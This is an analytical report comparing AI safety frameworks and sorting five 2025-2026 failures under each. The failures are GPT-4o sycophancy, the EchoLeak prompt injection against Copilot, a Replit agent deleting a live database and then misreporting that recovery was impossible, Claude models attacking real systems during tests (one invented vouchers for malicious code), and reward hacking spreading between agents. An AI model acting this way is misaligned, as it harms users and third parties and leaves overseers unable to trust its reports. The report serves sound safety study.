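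The best reply from proponents of guaranteed safe AI is that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Someone who tests a dosing agent on adults and then uses it on children has assumed, without writing it down, that the results carry over. This reply shows that formal guarantees are no worse than testing in this respect, but not that they can provide the high assurance the word "guarantee" implies.

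Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that the word "harm" is vague and that a simple substitute may fail once a capable system optimizes for it. They answered that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do, and that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. For example, it is hard to define what counts as correctly recognizing a pedestrian in every possible image, but fairly easy to require that a car not hit one.

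The paper's examples show that how hard a specification is to formalize depends on the task. For an AI that translates programs between programming languages, the specification is that the new program must do the same thing as the old one and lack certain kinds of security flaw. Engineers can formalize much of that today. For an AI that diagnoses disease, the specification is that it diagnose precisely and recommend effective treatment, and the world model is "a model of the human body". This restates the goal without saying how to formalize it.

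The difficulty can vary even within one application. A DNA synthesizer that provably refuses to make certain known pathogens needs little more than a list of them. Dalrymple and colleagues also proposed an AI that rejects any sequence someone could use to make a dangerous substance, which would require a model of how molecular structure causes disease.

### Specifications for a system that can do almost anything

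A related debate, still active in 2026, is whether developers should specify advanced AI the way engineers specify a bridge or a spacecraft part. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI complained in 2021 that people worried about AI catastrophe were wrongly rejecting the safety practices of other professions. A year later he called for hundreds of pages of specifications that would set out particular behaviors and tolerable errors for each area of use.

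The main objection is that people in those professions know in advance what their products must do. The engineer of a spacecraft sensor knows what it has to measure, how often, how accurately and at what temperatures. Nobody could write a comparable specification for an AI system that founds and runs a company, because much of its value would come from ideas that no one had thought of when the specification was written.

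A capable system that follows the letter of a specification will look for loopholes, however long the specification is. Defenders of specifications can answer that they need to list only what the system must not do, such as break the law, but that list would have the same problem. If developers could make the system follow the spirit of the list, they would hardly need the list, since "don't do bad things" would be enough. This is a strong argument against relying on length and detail.

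This argument is weaker against the rest of the engineering tradition, most of which skeptics of long specifications can accept. Spacecraft engineers also insist on understanding why a design works, and they run tests that could prove that understanding wrong. An AI system with the chance to seize power irreversibly would have to behave well the first time, much as a solar probe has to work on its first trip. The specification for such a system might have to describe its motives instead of its actions, and nobody yet knows how to write such a specification.

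A gatekeeper for a single task is still possible, since engineers can describe the job of a grid controller or a firewall. It is less clear whether people would settle for such systems when general-purpose agents can do much more. Dalrymple's original plan depended on an agreement to settle for them, and Ammann now considers such an agreement less likely to come in time. Without one, companies can keep releasing agents that no gatekeeper checks.

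## Two agendas of 2025: the Singapore Consensus and Google DeepMind's approach

Two research agendas from the spring of 2025 deal mostly with AI systems that nobody can prove safe. Google DeepMind published its agenda in April and sorts problems by the source of the harm. The Singapore Consensus followed in May and sorts them by stage, from assessing a risk to monitoring a finished system. Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark helped plan the Consensus, ten years after they and Daniel Dewey proposed the four-way division.

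*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) came between DeepMind's 2018 categories and these two agendas. It named four problems: robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety. Robustness still meant withstanding both rare events and attackers. Monitoring, which had been half of assurance in 2018, now had its own heading. It included watching for malicious users, whom the 2015 categories covered only if they were intruders, and searching for backdoors, for example in a face recognition system that someone has trained to admit anyone wearing a certain piece of jewelry. Alignment meant building models that pursue human values, which are hard to specify. External safety meant using machine learning to protect the settings in which people run AI systems, for example against cyberattacks. Proof was now only one item in a list of ways to make models robust.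 Hendrycks and colleagues expected the safety methods of software engineering to transfer poorly to trained networks, partly because a short patch can't rid a network of errors.

### Sorting by stage

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference on April 26. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and several government AI safety institutes. Russell and Tegmark were on the eight-person committee that prepared the first draft. The contributors include Richard Mallah, who made the 2017 map, and David Dalrymple. The draft drew on more than a dozen earlier documents, including Google DeepMind's, and the writers revised it to focus on points of broad agreement.

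| Area | Part | The work | Nearest 2015 category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | | Estimating how likely and how severe a harm is | None |
| Development | Specification and validation | Stating what the system should do and checking that people need it | Validity |
| Development | Design and implementation | Choosing data, training the model and assembling the system | None |
| Development | Verification | Gathering evidence that the system meets its specification | Verification |
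| Control | | Monitoring the finished system and intervening | Control |

Risk assessment is a new category because companies had begun to base release decisions on measurements of what a model could do. In an "uplift study", for example, researchers compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without an AI system's help. If the system helps a great deal, the developer may have to add safeguards or hold back its release.

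The three parts of development follow what the Singapore Consensus calls a classic safety engineering framework. Its glossary pairs validation with the question "did I build the right system?" and verification with "did I build the system right?", the same two questions that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark took from Boehm. The Singapore Consensus also quotes Weld and Etzioni's 1994 warning about public rejection, as the 2015 document did.

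The questions are the same, but the standard for verification is now much easier to meet. In 2015, verification meant proving that a system has certain formal properties. In the 2025 glossary, it means providing "qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees" that the system meets its specification. Most of the methods listed involve testing and inspection. In red-teaming, people attack a system to find out how it fails. Researchers also build "model organisms", small models with a deliberate flaw, to see whether a safety method catches it. Formal verification is a special case that gives complete certainty under stated assumptions, which is the old φ → ψ. The writers conceded that nobody could yet use it to give strong assurances about the behavior of the most capable systems. The broader definition suits trained networks, but it now covers both theorems and arguments that a critic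 could reasonably reject.

Inner alignment has no clear place in the Singapore Consensus. The document observes that scientists largely don't know what coherent goals today's systems have, if any, so alignment research in practice deals only with behavior. It puts the study of systems' goals under verification, as a branch of interpretability. Under validation, it warns that a specification may reward unacceptable behavior in new circumstances, and cites Shah and colleagues' 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization, although that paper is about the opposite case, in which the specification is correct.

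### Validity becomes a property of tests

The glossary has separate entries for validation and validity. Validity now means how well a test measures what it is meant to measure, and it has three kinds. Suppose a hospital gives its dosing agent 1,000 written cases to measure how cautious it is. The test lacks internal validity if the agent scores well because the correct answer is usually the second option. It lacks external validity if the agent does well on the written cases but badly with real patients. It lacks construct validity if it simply rewards low doses, because a cautious doctor sometimes gives a high one.

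The term "validity problem" can confuse readers of both documents, because in 2015 it meant a fault in the requirements or the assumptions, and in 2025 it means a fault in the measuring instrument. The meanings are still related, since a test score stands in for a trait much as a written requirement stands in for what people need, and either can be a poor substitute.

The newer meaning became more important as models learned to recognize tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a revision that followed a second conference, describes Apollo Research's evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model often remarked that it was probably being tested, so Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment. When a model suspects it is being tested, it may meet every requirement on the test, and the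 developers still learn little about how it will act elsewhere.

### Where security went

The Singapore Consensus has "Secure" in its subtitle but does not treat security as a separate area. It covers security topics across all three of its areas.

| Threat | Place in the 2025 document |
|---|---|
| Someone steals a model through the access given to outside auditors | Risk assessment |
| A user words a request so as to get past a model's safeguards (a "jailbreak") | Design, under robustness; verification, under adversarial testing |
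| Someone downloads a model and retrains it to remove the safeguards | Design, under robustness |
| Someone trains another model to imitate a private one | Design, under robustness |
| A customer uses a system to plan a crime | Control, under user monitoring |
| An intruder breaks in, or the system breaks out | Control, under containment |

Spreading security across the sections makes sense in a scheme based on stages, since an attacker can strike at any stage. A developer who followed the document stage by stage would encounter most of the threats, but might never draw up one threat model for the whole system, and attackers look for the weakest point anywhere in it. For example, a company could make its model very hard to jailbreak but leave the parameters on a poorly protected server.

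Imitation fits as poorly under robustness here as model theft did in the 2018 scheme. The remedies discussed, such as detecting suspicious patterns of requests, are ordinary security measures.

Defenses against tampering were weak in 2025, and a few dozen steps of further training on harmful data often undid them. The 2026 revision gives resistance to attacks its own heading within design but still has no chapter on security as a whole. It reports that a single competition produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI products, but also that developers' efforts had greatly increased the work needed to break their defenses.

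### A filter in two categories

The boundary between development and control depends on what counts as the system. The 2025 document illustrates this with an external filter that blocks questions about bioweapons. If the system is the language model alone, the filter is a control that people have placed on it. If the system is the model together with the filter, the filter is part of the design. (The caption that gives the example misnumbers the areas, but this is the only reading that fits their definitions.)

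The glossary favors the second answer, because it defines an AI system as one or more models plus other components "such as user interfaces or content filters". But the chapter on control gives a very similar filter, which screens a chatbot's replies, as an example of monitoring. This isn't an error, since the writers said that the areas overlap, but someone counting research projects by area could count the same filter under either.

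The choice matters more when someone reports a test result. Suppose a company finds that its model and filter together refuse 99 dangerous questions out of 100. If it then publishes the model's parameters, anyone can run the model without the filter, and the result doesn't apply to the model alone. Similarly, a limit on the infusion rate is part of the design for a company that sells pump and agent together, but a control for a hospital that adds it to an agent bought elsewhere.

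### Control reaches into society

In 2015, control was about whether people could still direct a system once it was running. The 2025 glossary defines it as monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed, often in a feedback loop. This is close to what control engineers mean by the term, and it doesn't mention people, so a filter that works without human involvement counts as control.

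The chapter still covers human involvement, in sections on off-switches and on humans who override a system's decisions. Containment has moved into the chapter from security, and goal stability has moved from validity, where the Future of Life Institute's 2015 survey had placed it. Goal stability now shares a section with corrigibility.

The writers also drew on Ashby's law, a principle from the early study of control systems. As they stated it, safety guarantees are generally possible only if the controller is at least as complex as the thing it controls. They inferred that people's limited speed and attention naturally restrict which systems people could ever oversee. This is plausible when a person has to judge every action of a fast and versatile agent. It is too strong as a rule about guarantees, because how complex the controller has to be depends on what it must guarantee. A simple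 cap on the infusion rate, for example, holds however complex the dosing agent is.

The largest change is that control now extends beyond the AI system itself. The 2025 chapter includes tracking where AI chips go, labeling AI-generated images, giving agents identities that websites can check, and preparing institutions to recover from accidents and misuse. Few of these would have counted as control in 2015. For example, a label on a fake photograph may protect the people who see it, but it doesn't help anyone correct or stop the system that made it.

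The 2026 revision partly reversed this. It made societal resilience a fourth area, citing the growing number of incidents as evidence that prevention was not enough, and moved the monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem there, so control again concerns particular systems. Control also gained the monitoring of models' written reasoning, which had been under verification, and lost its sections on corrigibility and off-switches. A companion report on AI agents covers some of that subject. Its ten principles include interruptibility, human oversight and "least privilege", the security engineering rule that nobody should have more access than a task requires. Guaranteed safe AI moved from design to verification. The glossary's definitions of validation, validity, verification, assurance and control did not change.

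"Control" has also come to name a field of research on preventing harm from AI models that may be untrustworthy.

### Google DeepMind's four sources of harm

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* covers only severe harm, meaning incidents large enough to significantly harm humanity, so a self-driving car crash doesn't qualify. It concerns systems that match or exceed the top 1 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It groups risks by the kind of remedy each needs, which depends largely on who, if anyone, intends harm.

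| Area | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately has the system cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker gets help attacking critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | A system gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | An agent running a power grid overloads a line that it doesn't know needs maintenance |
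| Structural risks | Harm arises from interactions among many people, organizations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it | AI systems gradually take over political and economic decisions |

The researchers said the areas are "not a categorization", because they overlap and don't cover everything. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out a copy of itself, which would be both misalignment and misuse. They suggested applying the remedies for both.

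The four areas leave out a developer that deliberately uses its own system to do harm. Misuse and misalignment are both defined as harm against the developer's intent, and mistakes and structural risks are harms that nobody intends. The 2015 definition of security had a similar gap.

Google DeepMind's paper deals mainly with misuse and misalignment. The researchers thought ordinary safety engineering would prevent most severe mistakes, except in military uses and in the case of an AI scientist that invents something dangerous without realizing it. One ordinary measure is a "shield", a program that checks each action before it takes effect, which engineers have used with an AI system that cools data centers. The paper leaves out structural risks because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which a single developer can't supply.

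### What it means for a system to know

The line between misalignment and mistakes depends on the word "knowingly", which the researchers interpreted very broadly. A system counts as knowing if the reason for its harmful output lies in the system or its training, even if it can't put the reason into words. A lending model that rejects applicants because part of its network responds to their ethnicity is misaligned. A chatbot that tells a joke about death to someone at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it where the user was.

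This test has a practical advantage. If the reason for the harm is inside the model, researchers can in principle find it by examining the model, whereas misuse also depends on who uses the system and how.

But the test doesn't always separate deliberate harm from mistakes. The gridworld agents that walked into lava when the bridge moved could see the lava. They failed because they had learned a fixed route in training, so the cause lay in the system. By the broad definition they were misaligned, although their failure looks like a clear case of a mistake. Langosco and colleagues' distinction between competent and incompetent failures captures the difference better.

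The paper names two sources of misalignment, specification gaming (also called reward hacking) and goal misgeneralization. These correspond roughly to failures of outer and inner alignment, though the researchers caution that their causes may be hard to separate. In their example, a coding system earns a reward for each change that programmers accept and deploy. It learns to get changes accepted, which usually requires good code but sometimes requires only tests that are easy to pass. Once its developers trust it with more permissions, it inserts a vulnerability that lets it deploy its code without review. The reward was flawed from the start, but the worst harm came when the system pursued its learned goal in a new situation.

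### Two lines of defense against misalignment

The first defense is to train a model that has the right goal. Since people can't easily judge the work of a system more capable than they are, this defense relies on amplified oversight. For example, two copies of a model might each show a human judge the flaws in the other's answer, so that a copy that hides an error risks having the other expose it. Developers then train the model on these judgments. They also search for situations in which it still behaves badly and add those to the training.

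The other line of defense assumes the first has failed. The developer treats the model like an employee who may be working against the company, and limits what the model can reach, records what it does and watches for suspicious behavior. A monitor that uses little compute can check everything and pass the doubtful cases to a more capable one that uses more.

In the 2015 division, the training defense addresses validity, and the fallback combines security with control. To keep the two defenses from failing together, the researchers recommended that monitors rely, as far as possible, on different techniques from those used in training. A model trained to satisfy its monitor may learn to hide bad behavior instead of giving it up.

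Proof plays a small part in the plan, which mostly leaves aside formal methods as one of several longer-term bets. Developers would instead write a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. The simplest argument is that the system couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried. The researchers thought this was enough for the models of early 2025 but might soon stop working. A year later, it was already failing for misuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that several developers could no longer rule out a high risk that their models would help someone make biological weapons. The argument closest to verification in the 2015 sense is that people understand the model well enough to certify that its outputs are always safe, but this was still far off.

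### The same locks for users and models

Many security measures defend against both misuse and misalignment because they work the same way whether the adversary is a person or the model itself. A developer has to keep thieves from copying a model's parameters, since they could retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. A misaligned model might also try to copy its own parameters to an outside computer. Strictly limiting access to the parameters and logging every attempt to reach them help in both cases.

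An outsider can also hijack a well-aligned model, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page that the model reads. The model then behaves like a disloyal insider, though the malice is the outsider's. A sandbox, a closed environment in which the model runs, limits the damage regardless of who is to blame. The researchers suggested minimizing the part of the sandbox that everything else relies on and proving that its code is correct. Verified kernels such as seL4 had much the same role in the 2015 document.

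Developers can restrict a model more tightly than a person. The paper suggests that a coding agent might have permission to read the whole internet but write to only a few approved sites. A human programmer does too many different things to work under such limits. The same may be true of an agent whose users want it to do nearly anything, so the benefit depends on keeping the agent's tasks narrow.

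Training a model to have the right goals may not help against misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argued that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want to do harm. They thought alignment methods without this drawback were possible in principle. They recommended robustness, control methods and, above all, good governance.

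Google DeepMind's definitions partly answer this, because they measure alignment against the developer's intent. A model that refuses to help a terrorist is aligned if its developer wanted it to refuse. But alignment in this sense protects the public only as long as the developer means well and prevents other people from obtaining the model.

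## Five failures of 2025 and 2026 sorted under each scheme

The people who devised these schemes also chose the examples, so the examples tend to fit the categories well. Sorting failures that nobody chose to illustrate a scheme is a harder test. Of the five below, three involve products on sale, one happened during safety tests, and one comes from a set of experiments.

The sorting is this report's own, because the companies and researchers involved mostly described the failures in other terms. Google DeepMind meant its four sources of harm only for severe incidents. None of these five failures was nearly that severe, so the sorting applies its definitions to smaller harms.

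### A model that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was far too sycophantic. It validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff could see the problem by Sunday, April 27. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Many people were still exposed, because 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

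OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and agreement with the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI initially assessed that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

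Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal takes 3 points off a flattering answer and that two of the changes each add 2. A flattering answer still loses a point with either change alone, but it gains one with both, so training pushes the model toward flattery. A team that tests each change separately will miss this effect.

OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The results of its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) highlighted OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

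The model did well on users' ratings, but these were a poor measure of the quality people needed, which makes this a validity failure. However, the Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so if it is the requirement, ψ, the model violated ψ and the failure belongs to verification. As with the Mars Climate Orbiter, the classification depends on which document counts as the requirement. Validity seems to fit the training better, because ratings stood in for quality there. Verification fits the release better, because OpenAI had a written requirement and did not test for it.

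This failure is easier to classify under the later schemes. It is a specification problem because the reward signals, which were the design specification, differed from the ideal specification. It is also a failure of outer alignment, since the training reward favored the bad answers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model clearly had "different goals than they want for it". He was comparing the model with OpenAI's wishes, and a faulty reward is enough to explain that gap without inner misalignment. Under Google DeepMind's definitions the failure is misalignment, because the cause lay in the training, though nobody has shown that the model "knew" in any ordinary sense that it was doing harm.

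### A stranger's email and an office assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's own emails and files. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that the text of a single email from an outsider could steer Copilot into disclosing that material, without anyone at the company clicking on anything. They called the flaw EchoLeak. Microsoft finished fixing it in May and the researchers published their findings on June 11, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported that customers did not have to do anything and that there was no evidence that criminals had used the flaw. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes it as the first real-world case of its kind in a working product.

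EchoLeak was intentional manipulation by an unauthorized party, which is exactly what the 2015 definition of security covers. It fits the companion survey's question, "How can I prevent unauthorized access?", less well, because Copilot already had access to the files and the outsider did not need it. Copilot did not reliably tie an instruction to someone entitled to give it, a mistake similar to that of the British bank that failed to tie a customer's PIN to the account.

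The 2018 scheme puts the flaw under robustness, where attackers are one kind of disturbance. This is correct but a poor guide to the repair, because it suggests training the model to withstand hostile text. A model that resists 99 hostile emails out of 100 will still fail against someone who sends 100. Limiting what the assistant can send outside the company helps regardless of how the email is worded. The 2018 scheme classes that limit as enforcement, which falls under assurance.

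EchoLeak does not fit under outer or inner alignment. Blaming the reward, on the grounds that training had rewarded the model for following instructions regardless of their source, would make nearly every successful attack on a model a training error, and the term would be too broad to be useful. Google DeepMind's "misuse" comes closer, but it refers to a user who deliberately has the system do harm, and the sender of the email was not a Copilot user.

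### An agent that deleted a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin of SaaStr was building software with Replit's AI coding agent. The agent deleted his live production database even though he had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing. The public record consists mostly of posts by Lemkin and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, so this failure is less well documented than the others.

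Three things went wrong. The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and nothing in Replit's software enforced it. The agent also had permissions it did not need. Masad wrote, in a post reproduced by LatestLY, that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which "should never be possible". Finally, the agent falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the database because it had destroyed every version. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually and suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the options. Masad, quoted in The Stack, said that restoring a project took one click.

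This is mainly a control failure, since a person ordered the agent to make no changes and the order had no effect. The false report about recovery made it worse. Dietterich and Horvitz wanted automated systems to give people the critical information when handing over control, but this agent gave its user wrong information at that moment, and a user who believed it might have abandoned the data. One could also call this a verification failure, with the freeze as ψ, but a passing order from one customer is hardly a specification that Replit designed its product to meet.

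In the 2018 scheme, the failure falls under assurance because enforcement was missing. An example of enforcement is a database rule that blocks deletions regardless of what the agent decides.

The schemes that classify failures by what happened inside the model are hard to apply to this case. Choosing between outer and inner misalignment requires knowing what the agent's training had rewarded, which the public accounts don't cover. The agent's own explanation, reported by Tom's Hardware, was that it had "panicked instead of thinking". This is little help, because a model can produce a plausible account of its behavior without access to the cause. Google DeepMind's distinction between misalignment and mistakes is just as hard to apply. The agent had been given the order, which suggests misalignment, but it may not have registered which database it was working on, which would point to a mistake.

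### Security tests on the open internet

The fourth failure is the most serious and the hardest to sort. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations during tests. In September, the company added a fourth incident, from January.

An outside company, Irregular, had built all the tests. In each, a model's task was to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions described the setting as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

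| Model | What happened | How the model described its targets |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered one security company's database | Nearly always as part of a simulation |
| Internal research model | It broke into an unrelated organization's system, then stopped | As simulated, until it recognized a real company |
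| Opus 4.7 | It took user data from a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and deleted a user's account | As real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It entered an outside organization's system after failing to quit the task | As part of the exercise |

At first sight this is close to a textbook case of a false environment assumption. The testers reasoned that if the environment was sealed (φ), then no attack could harm anyone outside it (ψ). The environment was not sealed, so the conclusion did not hold. In its July account, Anthropic took nearly this view, describing the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test.

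The same event is a verification failure if the system being assessed is the test environment, because its specification required it to block outside traffic and it didn't. That requirement (ψ) was also an assumption (φ) for the other system, so the classification depends on which system is being assessed.

The Claude models saw a great deal of evidence that they were on the real internet, however, which weakens the textbook reading. On September 9 Anthropic published a longer assessment and largely withdrew its first judgment. It concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that stood in the way of their task. It also wrote that it should not have made strong claims about what the models believed based on what they had written.

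The evidence against Mythos 5 is strong. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result from the incident separately, the copies judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly labeled incoming evidence as real in only 1 percent of its actions. The researchers then replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but it still went ahead in about 45 percent of them, much the same as before. Attempts by the original route fell to zero only when the researchers added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, and even then the model sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

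Opus 4.7, by contrast, had already described the company as real, so a false belief that it was in a simulation can't explain what it did. Its false belief was about permission. When researchers added further proof that the company was real, the model acted against it in 67 percent of replays, compared with 69 percent without the proof. A notice forbidding access cut this to 23 percent, nearly all of it reading pages or data, and a direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. None of the original instructions had stated which systems were off limits, so much of the fault in this model's case lay in an incomplete ψ.

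This kind of behavior also occurred when a model was deliberately given internet access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provided that access to Mythos 5 for a test in late July, as AISI's *Incident Report* explains. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In one run, it mistakenly treated a stranger's open-source project as part of the network it was supposed to attack. When the project's maintainer rejected its malicious code, the model invented other people to vouch for the code, but the maintainer rejected it again.

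Anthropic replayed that run too. Adding a warning about harm to real people to the model's notes before the attack began cut the share of replays in which it attacked from 83 percent to 13 percent. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2 percent of replays, and in only 5 percent when given explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. Three other models started the attack in 0 to 13 percent of comparable replays, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, so the tendency was unusually strong in Mythos 5.

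The false assumption φ explains how the models in Irregular's tests reached real systems. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed, and that is surely right. But the false assumption doesn't explain why Mythos 5 kept going. An engineer could preserve the textbook reading by adding to φ that the model will weigh evidence about its surroundings fairly. But that is a claim about the model's own conduct, so it should be a requirement rather than an assumption about the environment. Both accounts are needed, and the September one covers more of what happened after the models reached real systems.

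The replays warrant some caution because they start from transcripts in which a model was often already misbehaving, and most of the evidence comes from the company that made the models. Anthropic has engaged METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate, initially for eight weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

The July and September accounts also lead to different classifications under Google DeepMind's definitions. The models made a mistake if they lacked the information that the systems were real, but they were misaligned if they had that information and explained it away. The classification depends on whether the models acted "knowingly", and researchers had to run hundreds of replays to say anything about that.

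It is unclear whether this was a failure of outer or inner alignment, because Anthropic could not find a single cause in training. It did find that many of its training environments are simulations, so the conclusion "this isn't real" was usually correct there. The case resembles CoinRun, except that the models may have carried over a habit of belief rather than a goal. Anthropic also regrets its choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained one version with some early exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is blocked, and another without them. It released the second because staff found it much more usable. In a later comparison, the released model averaged 4.1 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, while a version trained with more such exercises averaged 2.8.

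### Cheating that spreads between agents

The last failure comes from 17 experiments on teams of agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). The experiments used 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once per round of work. About four-fifths of the agents used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Every agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade code written to fit particular tests and told agents to give up and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass. In the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which usually labeled code "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests.

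| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, first round, record still empty | 33% |
| In a team, only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, a teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |

Vaid traced the 33 percent to one sentence in the team instructions, stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while agents in teams with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

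Catching the cheat did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment an AI reviewer read every submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats, 59 cheated, even though nearly all the cheats were marked as rejected. Honest agents could help by posting a warning in the team's chat, but warnings worked better before the cheat was marked as accepted. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the teammate's code had no label, and 82 percent did if the record already marked it as accepted.

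Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. But when the networks in that experiment moved to another problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Agents may treat the record as permission to cheat, or they may use it to learn a method that works. Both probably play a part in these results. Agents copied the identical cheat much more often when it was labeled "accepted", which suggests they took the record as permission. But most of them copied it even when it was labeled "rejected", which suggests they were using the record as instructions. All the tasks were programming problems with one bad test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the rates may not apply to other work.

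The models' parameters, their training reward and whatever goals they had learned were the same at 7 percent as at 94 percent, so calling the failure outer or inner misalignment can't explain the difference. A defender of the distinction could reply that the models had always been disposed to cheat when cheating seemed acceptable, and that the record only revealed this. That is partly right. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases even when it could see an accepted cheat, so susceptibility depends partly on the model. But anyone who had tested gpt-5.6-luna one agent at a time would have measured 7 percent and expected about the same from a team.

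The larger a team of agents, the more likely it is that at least one will cheat. If each of 16 agents cheats 7 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or about 69 percent. The automatic check then accepts the cheat, and the other agents all see it.

The form φ → ψ can only awkwardly describe a team. Suppose an engineer proved that each agent obeys the rule as long as all the accepted work it reads is honest. Each agent's φ would then depend on the other agents' ψ. In the delivery robot, the dependence ran only one way, since the planner relied on the position estimate. In a team where the agents all read each other's work, one violation makes φ false for all the readers at once.

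Treating the whole team as the system is simpler. The visible tests are then its stated requirement, and because one of them is wrong, the failure falls under validity and specification. Only Google DeepMind's scheme has a category, structural risks, for harm that arises between systems. Harm qualifies only if no change to a single participant would have prevented it. That is true when a third of the team cheats in the first round, but not when the trouble starts with a single planted cheater. Each agent also broke a rule it had just read, which looks like ordinary misalignment.

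### The verdicts compared

| Failure | 2015 categories | Specification, robustness, assurance | Outer and inner alignment | Google DeepMind's sources of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | Validity in training; verification at release | Specification | Outer | Misalignment |
| EchoLeak | Security | Robustness; the better remedy is assurance | Neither | Misuse, if an outsider counts as a user |
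| Replit's agent | Control | Assurance | Unknown | Misalignment or mistake |
| Claude in real systems | Validity, with failures of containment (security) and control | Robustness and assurance; specification for Opus 4.7 | Unknown | Mistake (July account); misalignment (September account) |
| Cheating that spreads | Validity, for the team as a whole | Specification | Can't explain the rise from 7% to 94% | Misalignment, partly structural |

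The schemes agree most closely on the flattering model. All four place the fault in how OpenAI measured quality in training. This agreement is less impressive than agreement among four independent opinions would be, because "specification problem" and "outer misalignment" mean nearly the same thing when the reward is at fault.

The schemes conflict most over Replit and the Claude incidents. Control and assurance concern the arrangements around a model, meaning what it can reach, who is watching, and whether anyone can undo the damage, while inner alignment and misalignment concern the model itself. When both are at fault, a scheme built around one tends to leave out the other, and a company that prefers one explanation can usually find a scheme to support it. In its July account, Anthropic blamed the arrangements, but its own September assessment shows that this explanation was incomplete.

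The classification matters in practice because it determines who has to fix the problem, and Replit's case is the clearest example. Had the failure been classified as misalignment, the work would have gone to whoever trained the model, and they would first have had to find out why the agent ignored the freeze. Classifying it as a control failure led Masad to fixes that were all outside the model and didn't require knowing the cause. Replit began separating development databases from live ones, improved its tools for restoring data, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

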